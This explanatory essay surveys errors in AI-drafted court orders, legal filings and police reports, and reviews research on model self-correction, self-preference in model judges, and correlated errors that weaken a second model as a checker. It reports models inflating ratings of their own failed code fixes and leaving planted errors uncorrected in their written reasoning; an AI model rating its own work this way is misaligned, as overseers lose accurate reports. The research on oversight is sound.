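In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether AI was responsible, and each confirmed that a staff member had used it.

One was Julien Neals in New Jersey, whose opinion concerned a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The opinion attributed invented quotes to the defendants and, according to the lawyer's letter described in the ABA Journal, misstated the outcomes or holdings of three cases. Neals (2025) explained in a letter to the courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, without telling anyone and against the rules of both the judge's chambers and the law school.

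The other judge was Henry Wingate in Mississippi, who had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, as Arrington (2026) recounts in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. The order also quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law and relied on declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "drafting assistant" to bring together public information from the case file.

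Both judges said that their drafts normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but that their chambers had published an early draft that skipped this process. If so, the two original orders are not evidence that careful reviewers miss AI errors, because the review never took place. Wingate's order does show that a judge's signature doesn't prove a draft was reviewed, since Arrington reports that Wingate signed it.

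The correction of the Mississippi order is better evidence of a failed review. The state listed errors in the order two days after it appeared, and Wingate's chambers replaced it with a corrected version. That version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the news outlet Mississippi Today publicly questioned the citation that same month.

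The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the state's motion lists wrong parties, misquoted law, unsupported facts and the four unknown people, but no invented case. The chambers seem to have corrected what the state had found without checking the rest. Wingate does not explain in the letter who reviewed the corrected version, so the chambers may have skipped the full process a second time. But someone revised the text after a clear warning, and looking up the invented case would have exposed the mistake.

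In October 2026 a federal appeals court overturned Wingate's later injunction and moved the case to another judge, citing "extraordinarily grave errors". Wingate had told the Senate that the mistakes did not affect his core legal reasoning. The appeals court disagreed and found that he had also misread Supreme Court precedents. Nobody has established whether AI contributed to those misreadings.

Skipped reviews and reviews that miss errors need different remedies. A court can prevent skipped reviews by blocking publication of an order until someone records that the review is complete. More careful reviewers wouldn't solve that problem, because the draft never reaches them. To keep a review from missing errors, the court needs to have the whole document checked, including the parts nobody has complained about.

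Wingate's new procedures mostly address failures in review. A second law clerk must independently review every draft before it reaches him, and staff must print every cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it. An invented case will be obvious because staff will have nothing to print. Printed cases would not reveal an invented plaintiff, so the second clerk also has to compare the order with the case file. Neals had already prohibited using AI for research and drafting, and he has now put the ban in writing and strengthened his review process.

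Both judges mention in footnotes that their citation-checking software contains AI and that clerks are expected to verify its results. Both chambers therefore had an AI checker available when a staff member used AI to help draft the original order, but nobody ran the drafts through it.

### Fabricated citations in filings

Invented citations are much more common in what lawyers and litigants send to courts. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on material that an AI had made up. It held nearly 250 cases in August 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025), and 1,545 on 4 June 2026, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The legal software company Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 cases there on 12 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American, so the database had grown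 by about five cases a day since June.

Many of these filings had no lawyer to review them. TheNote's *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds* summarises research in which people representing themselves accounted for more than 60% of the documented American incidents.

The count can't be turned into an error rate because it includes only errors that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it was aware of such incidents anecdotally but did not track them nationally. Nobody knows how many filings AI has helped to draft either, and state courts alone receive about 15 million civil cases a year. The growth in the count could come from wider use of AI or from judges who now know what to look for, even if the average AI draft is getting better.

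When lawyers are responsible for the errors, the usual explanation is again that nobody checked the AI's work. The Fifth Circuit, which removed Wingate from his case, fined a lawyer $2,500 for using AI to write most or all of a reply brief without verifying it. In May 2026, another lawyer blamed "tight time constraints" for invented quotations in a motion he had drafted with Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026).

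Extra reviewers do not help if each assumes that someone else has checked. TechYes' *Judge slams lawyers ai bogus research* describes a lawsuit against the insurer State Farm in which one law firm used AI to outline a brief and sent the outline to a second firm, which used it in the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the research. The judge, Michael Wilner, found that at least two of the cited authorities did not exist, but wrote that the invented material had almost ended up in a judicial order. If it had, it would have passed through two law firms and a court, each making it look more reliable.

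The second firm then submitted a corrected brief, in which Wilner found considerably more invented material. Ars Technica's *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case* (2026) describes a New York judge who took the rare step of ending a lawsuit because a lawyer kept answering requests for corrections with documents that contained fake citations. Together with Wingate's corrected order, these cases suggest that people can miss crude errors even when they know a document is unreliable. They are a selection of the worst cases, though, because briefs that lawyers correct properly don't make the news.

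An invented case is also one of the easiest errors to catch, since anyone with a legal database can look it up. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, PelAIkan. It is harder to catch a brief that misrepresents what a real case decided, because someone has to read the decision. Charlotin's database records both kinds of error. For example, a Pennsylvania entry from May 2026 lists one fabricated case and two misrepresented ones. Misrepresented cases are probably under-counted, because fewer people will notice them.

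I expect these subtler errors to make up a growing share of all errors, because lawyers increasingly have research tools that retrieve real cases before generating text, which should make wholly invented cases rarer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which such tools still hallucinated 17 to 33% of the time. That study appeared in 2025 and tested tools that are now out of date, so current tools may hallucinate less often.

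A quick check of a few citations may be especially misleading. In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can write several sound paragraphs before it invents a case, so a lawyer who checks the beginning may relax just before the error. They derive this from a highly simplified mathematical model of one part of a language model. That is weak evidence about when real systems fail, but the advice to check every citation doesn't depend on it.

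*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students, who rated how often they verify AI output. Those who had come across several fabricated citations averaged 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. Lawyers may learn to check after finding fabrications, but students who check more will also find more of them, so the survey can't show whether the checking or the fabrications came first.

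Opposing lawyers often find fake citations, and judges sometimes do, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Opposing lawyers are a weaker check if they also rely on AI. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports that a judge removed lawyers after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue. If neither side reads the cases, court staff have to find the errors, and at least in Los Angeles they are short of time.

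### Experiments with law students

Court records can't show how often lawyers catch an AI's errors before filing. Experiments could, but most measure the speed and quality of the work instead of counting the errors reviewers miss.

Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment with 206 law students, published by Nielsen and colleagues in 2024, that compared two ways for AI to help people read a legal complaint. When AI highlighted the original text, the students needed 30% less time, with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work.

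One plausible reason is that a summary is a second document. Readers have to either check it against the complaint, which uses up the time it was supposed to save, or trust it. Highlighting keeps them in the original, where the surrounding text is still visible. It can still direct attention away from an important passage that the AI failed to mark, so the students may have missed something even though no loss was measured.

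In an earlier trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, which Worledge and colleagues also summarise, 59 law students completed legal drafting assignments with or without GPT-4. Those with access worked much faster, and the quality of their work changed little or not at all. A 2025 trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, came closer to measuring missed errors. It gave 127 law students six legal tasks to do with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or with no AI. Both tools improved the work overall. Students using Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, handed in about as many hallucinations as students without AI. Those using o1-preview handed in more, so whatever review they did missed some of the false content it produced.

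No published experiment appears to have had judges review AI-drafted rulings with planted errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review offers reassuring evidence that judges often override computed risk scores, but it deliberately excluded research on AI-generated documents, so it doesn't show whether judges catch errors in them. A judge can override a score by choosing a different outcome, but she has to open the case file to find an invented plaintiff.

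### Police reports from body-camera audio

AI drafting can affect a criminal case before any lawyer sees it. Axon, a major supplier of police body cameras, introduced Draft One in 2024. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into the narrative section of a police report. The officer fills in marked gaps, edits the text and signs it. Prosecutors use police reports when they decide on charges, and judges may rely on them when they consider an arrest or bail, although a report is not itself an official decision.

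The officer, like a doctor reviewing a visit note, was there and can check the draft against memory. But the model works only from audio, so if the officer saw a man put something in his pocket and nobody mentioned it, the draft will leave it out unless the officer adds it. The draft may also influence the officer's memory, which matters more than it does for a doctor because the officer may later have to testify.

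Prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police in 2024 that they would not accept reports written with AI. They cited an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. One example doesn't establish an error rate, and officers also make mistakes in reports they write themselves. The time savings are also uncertain. A randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, published in 2024, found that AI drafting did not make report writing faster. The trial did not measure how many of the AI's errors officers caught.

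Axon offers police departments an optional setting that inserts obvious errors into drafts, which the officer must remove before submitting the report. The setting makes it harder to sign a draft unread, but removing obvious errors doesn't show that the officer would notice a plausible one, such as a sentence attributed to the wrong speaker.

In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One did not save its first drafts. Once an officer had finished editing, nobody could tell what the officer had changed or which words came from the model. The group also reported that an Axon manager had described not saving drafts as a deliberate choice to spare police and prosecutors "disclosure headaches".

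Since January 2026, California law has required police departments to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report, and to record who used the AI and which footage it worked from. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that its contents are true. Utah's 2025 law also requires disclosure and a statement that the author has checked the report for accuracy, but it does not require departments to keep the draft.

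A saved draft is most useful alongside the recording. Suppose the AI draft quotes a suspect as saying "I hit him", but the suspect says "I didn't hit him" on the recording, and the signed report repeats the draft. A defence lawyer with all three can show that the AI introduced the error and the officer's review missed it. Without the recording, she would see only that the draft and the report match, and couldn't tell whether the officer had checked the words.

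## Can a model find its own mistakes?

Doctors and lawyers miss many of the errors in AI drafts, so one possible safeguard is to have the model reread its own work before a person sees it. The agents in DraftNEPABench did this with every section they wrote. Self-review can fail when a model has a blind spot for its own errors and leaves alone a mistake it would correct in someone else's text. Such a model would not flag the permit's wrong leak limit. Self-review can also fail because of self-preference, which means the model rates its own work more highly than the quality warrants. It might give the section nine out of ten when other judges would give it six.

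### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to do so or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same wrong statement in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model must continue a reply of its own that already begins "The answer is 3." If the model corrects the user but not itself, lack of knowledge can't be the reason.

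The benchmark contains 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school maths problems with a planted error in the solution, and 448 harder problems with errors that a language model really made. Tsui defines the blind-spot rate as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when the error is the user's)

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer. If a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors when they come from the user, but from only 28 when the same errors appear in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%.

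That is close to the 64.5% average Tsui found across 14 freely downloadable models. None was running as a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Tsui also tried adding the word "Wait" after the model's own error and letting the model continue.

| Task | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Model's reply plus "Wait" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
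| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models evidently could correct themselves but weren't doing so. The test covered only two closed models because most companies don't let outsiders write the start of a model's reply. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 52.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4%. On the trivial questions, Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of the user's errors but only 42.7% of its own.

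Adding "Wait" to make a model reconsider a passage would be less useful in a permit than in Tsui's test, where the word always followed a short passage that contained an error. In a document with hundreds of figures, most passages are correct, and asking the model to reconsider them can introduce errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites research in which self-correction turned some right answers into wrong ones.

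### Why the speaker matters

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to teach a model how to converse. People prefer polished answers, so the examples rarely show a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However". In the usual training sets, the median example had none. In two sets generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. When Tsui trained a small model on 5,306 examples from one of those sets, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

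*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined how the apparent source of a wrong claim affects whether a model rejects it. Chat software tags each piece of text by source, such as a user's message, a tool's result or the model's own reasoning. The researchers put a wrong claim into a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit it. In other versions, they also repeated the claim, character for character, as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. They counted how often the model explicitly rejected the claim in each version.

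Repeating the claim as a user's message raised the rejection rate by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. The other two showed no significant change. On logic puzzles, Llama 3.3 never rejected the claim in its own reasoning but rejected it 93.3% of the time when it came from a user. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate on arithmetic rose from 53.3% to 93.3%. Each figure comes from only 30 problems, but many of the differences are too large to be due to chance.

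Repeating a claim under a new speaker also sets it apart from the surrounding text. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues set the claim apart with brackets or tags that named no speaker. They attribute part of the improvement to this boundary and the rest to the speaker's role. On their account, the model needs the claim presented as a separate item that it can reject. That fits the results for AI checkers of medical notes, which did better when they worked from a list of facts.

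The models in this experiment often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same behaviour in DeepSeek's R1 family. On school maths, the R1 models gave the right final answer but left a planted error uncorrected in their written reasoning in 55 to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%.

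Silent correction is harmless in a maths test, where only the final answer counts, but not in a permit, because every statement in it counts. Suppose the model writes a leak limit of 60 in the permit conditions, then uses the correct 40 to calculate how much gas could reach the site fence. The calculation is right, but the permit still allows 60 and nobody has been warned. This is better than having 60 in both sections, because a reviewer who compares them could notice the contradiction.

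### Do reasoning models still have the blind spot?

Reasoning models mostly don't have the blind spot that Tsui measured, and their blind-spot rates were small and sometimes negative. In school maths, one of them, a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training on DeepSeek's reasoning, recovered from 91.6% of its own errors and 88.9% of the user's. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning model gpt-oss-20B already rejected 76.7% of wrong claims in its own reasoning, and changing the speaker did not significantly raise that share. The leading commercial models now reason before they answer, so Tsui's 64.5% average is a poor guide to them.

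A model may be too lenient with work it has just finished. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to fix real software bugs and rate each fix from 0 to 10 for correctness. The model gave its rating in the same reply as the fix, in a later turn, or in a new conversation where the fix appeared in a user's message. Software tests then showed which fixes worked.

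When the model rated fixes in a new conversation, it scored a working fix above a failing one 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when it rated the fix later in the same conversation and 89% when it did so in the same reply. GPT-5, a reasoning model, inflated its ratings mainly for fixes that failed. Letting models reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias. A reasoning model can therefore correct an error during a calculation and still overrate its finished work. The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

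A more serious limitation is that most of these experiments use planted errors. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own errors as if the user had made them. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. This would be expected if a model's own errors cluster where its knowledge is weakest, since planted errors can also fall where its knowledge is strong.

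*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that this problem could grow as models improve. In a small test of older models, weaker ones corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The proposed explanation, still a hypothesis, is that a strong model no longer makes the easy mistakes, so the ones that remain are hard for it to see. This applies better to reasoning errors than to copying errors such as a wrong leak limit. A checker with the design document can look up the right limit, whereas the models in the maths tests had nothing to consult.

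### When better work looks like bias

Counting how often a judge (here, a model that scores or ranks answers) picks its own answer over a competitor's is an obvious but flawed way to measure self-preference, because the best model should pick its own answer most of the time.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided this by having several judges rank the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The main measure is:

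rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias score is +2. Every judge ranks the same answer, so a model does not get a positive score just by writing good answers.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average. The most an answer can move in a list of eight is seven positions. Four of the judges show why the simple count misleads:

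| Judge | Own answer beat competitor | Average rank from all eight judges | Rank bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.89 | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 4.30 | +2.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.62 | +0.68 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.99 | +0.32 |

Opus is the most biased judge by the simple count, but the other judges also rated its answers the best. Qwen seems to show little bias by that count, but it still ranked its own weak answers a little higher than the others did. GPT-5.6 Sol stands out because the panel rated its answers only average. Rank bias is also flawed, because it can't be large for a model whose answers the other judges already rank near the top. They placed Opus's answers about second, so 0.97 is nearly the largest bias Opus could have shown.

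Raw scores can mislead in the opposite direction. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competition because it graded other answers even more strictly.

The bias remained when Ansari and colleagues removed the scoring criteria. It was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions, when the models judged simulated consultations instead of single answers. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found the same tendency in captioning. Twelve models that can read images all favoured their own captions after an adjustment for caption quality, and some also favoured captions from related models.

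Neither study shows that the models' judgements of their own work were wrong. The physicians' review of the medical answers was incomplete, so when GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its answer second and the other models rank it fifth, nobody can yet say which ranking is more accurate. A model can also get a positive score by being consistent, without favouring its own work. If it has learned that drug A is the best treatment, it will recommend drug A and then rate any answer that recommends drug A as accurate. If the right treatment is drug B, the patient still gets the wrong recommendation, and the model's review doesn't catch it.

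### How much bias remains

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies mistook confusion for self-preference. Those studies looked at cases where a judge had to choose between its own wrong answer and a better one. If the judge picks its own answer, say, 40% of the time, the reason may be that it can't tell which answer is right, since it has already failed the question, rather than that it favors its own work.

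To isolate self-preference, researchers can also show the judge another model's wrong answer to the same question, paired with the same better answer. If the judge picks its own wrong answer 40% of the time and the other model's 36% of the time, only four percentage points can be self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, votes for the other model's wrong answer accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

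The remaining 10.4% is an average over very different models. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of winning, and almost none of that was self-preference. The larger Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a 65.4% chance, 23.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Most of the models are old, but it's a little worrying that the larger ones tended to show more self-preference.

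For someone relying on a checker, a model that can't identify the right answer is not much better than one that favours its own, because both often choose wrong answers they wrote. The cause matters mainly because it determines the fix. Hiding the author's name might reduce favouritism, but it can't help a model identify the right answer.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge one another's choices instead of their writing. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored one another's sets from 1 to 7. No model could favour its own writing style, because every set came from the same list. The choices were still distinctive enough for a simple program to identify the model behind a set half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

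When the judges didn't know who had chosen a set, seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, the difference across all ten was 0.18 points. It disappeared when they also dropped two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Dropping them is debatable, but a second analysis that kept all ten and let the size of the bias vary between judges also found no significant self-preference overall.

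The researchers then took sets that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Sets labelled "own" scored 0.43 points higher than sets labelled "other", regardless of their true source. Six judges both raised their scores for "own" and lowered them for "other". In a follow-up with research proposals, the effect on overall scores was smaller, at about 0.2 points out of 10, and feasibility scores were slightly higher under the "other" label.

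Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found no self-preference. They had four models summarise 200 newspaper articles and made the summaries nearly equal in length, because judges had picked the longer summary 74% of the time. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, both wrote and judged summaries. The win rate it gave its own summaries was within 1.5 percentage points of the rate the other three judges gave them.

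That result covers only one model, and the study could have missed a small bias, since judges differed by up to 15.5 points on other models' summaries. The summaries were also so alike that swapping their order reversed one judge's preference in 53% of pairs. Zarei and colleagues therefore present the finding as a null result for their setting, not as evidence against self-preference in general.

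### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because each excludes different things before measuring the remaining bias. Ansari and colleagues hold the answer fixed but keep everything that could make it appealing to its own model, including style, choice of evidence and medical opinions. Roytburg and colleagues subtract whatever the judge would also have accepted from another model. The story sets contain no style and no facts that could be wrong, and the summaries are of the same article and the same length. It makes sense that the bias is largest in long medical answers, which contain the most choices for a model to agree with.

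A permit section is much more like a long medical answer than a list of story elements. The drafter decides which hazards to emphasise and which precedents to cite, and a checker built on the same model may tend to accept those choices. The medical study is therefore the best guide of the four to how a model might grade a permit it had drafted, though it can't show how many errors the model would miss.

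The evidence on labels is harder to reconcile. In the story experiment, labels changed scores considerably. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, the bias shrank by about 8%. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written a piece of code had very little effect, while leaving the code in the model's own turn had a large effect.

The wording may be part of the explanation. "Your own selection" clearly tells the model that the work is its own, whereas a name such as GPT-5.6 Terra does so only if the model connects that name with itself. The name may also make the model consider the reputation of the other models on the list. The task probably matters too. Code either works or doesn't, so a label has less room to influence the judgment. No fact settles whether a set of story elements is original, so a judge has more reason to rely on whatever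 else the prompt contains.

### What hiding the author can fix in a permit

An agency can easily remove both the author's name and the drafting conversation before a checker sees the permit. The case for removing the name is strongest when the checker has to make a judgement. Suppose the draft requires an inspection every 24 months and the checker has to assess whether that is often enough. No document contains the answer, so a note that the checker's own model wrote the draft could influence the assessment.

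Hiding who wrote the draft is better than giving it a false or hostile label. The story experiment suggests that a regulator's checker might mark an application down merely because the prompt attributes it to another AI, leading to needless questions for the applicant. The prompt also shouldn't tell the checker to trust the draft. The models Chen and colleagues tested adopted a wrong claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time by default, but a single instruction to trust the claim without verifying it removed that resistance. An agency that tells its checker to treat the drafter's extracts as verified could lose whatever it gained by hiding the author.

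Removing the drafting conversation should help most with slips, such as reading 40 in the design document and writing 60, because the model has the knowledge to catch them. A new session presents the draft as outside text, which *Cross-Context Review* predicts will remove the trigger for the blind spot. How independent such a check is remains a separate question.

Other errors would remain no matter who the prompt names as the author. A model that reads a garbled figure as 60 when drafting will read it as 60 again when checking. A model that confuses safety limits with operating ranges, as Gordian sometimes did, is likely to accept the same confusion in an anonymous draft.

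## Is a second AI model an independent check?

If a model tends to accept its own mistakes, a different model can check its draft, but this helps only to the extent that the checker rejects false claims the drafter accepts. When both accept the same false claim, such as an incorrect leak limit of 60 litres a minute, nobody gets a warning. How often this false agreement occurs depends on how accurate the two models are and how much their errors overlap.

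### The arithmetic of false agreement

Imagine a list of claims that are all false, and two models that judge each claim separately. Let p1 and p2 be the shares of the list that each model wrongly accepts. If their errors are independent, both models accept a share of p1·p2. If they tend to fail on the same claims, the share rises by the covariance of their errors, which is the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no error with probability p is √(p(1−p)). Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, therefore write the rate of false agreement as:

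FA = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2))

Suppose that out of 1,000 false claims, the drafter accepts 100 and the checker accepts 50. If their errors are independent, 5 claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, roughly 25 do. The maximum is 50, reached when the drafter also accepts every false claim that the checker accepts.

For a permit, the more useful figure is the checker's miss rate on false claims that the drafter accepts as true, which is 25 out of 100. A drafter mostly writes claims that it accepts, so these are the false claims the checker will mainly meet. An agency might choose a checker because it missed only 5% of the false claims in a benchmark, then find that it misses a quarter of those in the agency's own drafts. The checker has a better chance of catching slips, such as a wrong number, because the drafter itself would reject them if asked.

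### Does a different model family help?

Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities for 15 freely downloadable models from five families, using five sets of true and false claims. They read each model's verdicts from its text output and from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. With another kind, it was 0.42 for same-family pairs and 0.35 for different-family pairs.

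This drop in correlation hardly reduced false agreement. With the first kind of probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With the other kind, the figure was 8.4% for the same family and slightly higher, 8.9%, for different families. This is partly because some of the less accurate models were the only ones from their family in the study, so they appeared only in mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left those models out, mixing families still reduced false agreement by less than one percentage point with one kind of probe and not at all with the other.

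This is because correlation accounted for only about half of the false agreement. The rest came from the formula's p1·p2 term, which depends only on accuracy. The table applies the correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 to a drafter that accepts 10% of false claims.

| Checker | False claims it accepts | Correlation with drafter | Claims past both, per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same family | 5% | 0.36 | 29 |
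| Another family, equally accurate | 5% | 0.26 | 22 |
| Another family, less accurate | 8% | 0.26 | 29 |
| Same family, more accurate | 2.5% | 0.36 | 19 |

Switching to a checker from another model family is worthwhile if the new checker is as accurate as the old one. If it accepts 8% of false claims instead of 5%, the switch gains nothing. Halving the checker's error rate helps more than changing its family, because a lower error rate reduces both terms of the formula.

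The rate of false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, varying far more than the averages for model families. An agency would therefore learn more by testing two candidate models together on the kind of documents it handles than by checking that they come from different companies.

The models in this study judged fixed claims, not each other's drafts. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written. The models also gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and the comparison between model families used the probes, not the models' written answers. A current commercial model that is given the design document should accept far fewer false claims, which would lower false agreement however correlated the models' errors are.

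### Finding some shared errors without an answer key

An agency can't directly measure false agreement on a new permit because it doesn't know which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial workaround. They pair each claim with an opposite, so that exactly one is true, and ask both models about the two claims separately.

For the permit, the pair could be "the leak limit is more than 50 litres a minute" and "the leak limit is 50 litres a minute or less". Only one of these claims can be true, so if both models accept both, they share an error, and nobody needs to check the design document to detect it. Counting these cases gives a minimum rate of false agreement.

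The true rate can be much higher. If both models misread the 40 as 60, each will accept "more than 50" and reject "50 or less". Their answers are wrong but consistent, so they look the same as correct answers. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the test revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the set of claims. A model that rarely contradicts itself will get a low score even if it is often wrong, so a low score doesn't prove independence. The test also fails if someone mistakenly writes a pair in which both claims are true.

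The test shows that two models share errors but doesn't identify most of those errors. To find more of them, Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both models accepted by the probes' confidence. About 23% of the claims in the lowest-confidence tenth were false, compared with 10% of all the accepted claims. A reviewer with little time could start with those low-confidence claims. But the method requires access to a model's internal activity, which customers of commercial models don't usually have.

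### Better models make more similar mistakes

Two studies from 2025 suggest that the errors of different models become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked at random among the three wrong answers.

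Some of that overlap must come from the questions, since a well-designed wrong answer can mislead any model. But two accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than two weak ones, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models shared a developer. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An agency that bought its drafting model from one of these companies and its checking model from the other would have had almost no independent check on its drafts.

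*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more often two models agree than chance would produce given their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and its cause is still unclear.

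Goel and colleagues also found that models judging open-ended answers without an answer key gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The largest of three Qwen models, acting as judge, marked the smallest one's answers correct 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A model's preference for its own answers therefore seems to extend to those of related or similar models. Kim and colleagues attribute this to judges marking wrong answers as right when they would have given the same ones.

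Even if two models' errors become more similar, fewer errors may get past both. Suppose a drafter and a checker each accept 10% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. Out of 1,000 false claims, 37 get past both. If later versions each accept only 2% but the correlation doubles to 0.6, about 12 get past both. The final document is better, but the checker contributes less to it, because it now misses 61% of the drafter's errors instead of 37%. An agency could not detect this change by looking only at how rarely the checker objects.

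Both studies cover models from 2025 or earlier, and it is unclear whether the trend has continued. They also measure similarity on multiple-choice tests, whereas a model checking a permit with the right source document depends less on what it learned in training.

### Adding more reviewers

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

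In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence system without discussing their work with each other. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases. The programs were very good, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent.

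The programmers worked at two separate universities, but every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. More than one student, for example, forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They limited their conclusion to this one problem. Supporters of N-version programming still objected to the experiment, and the pair published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

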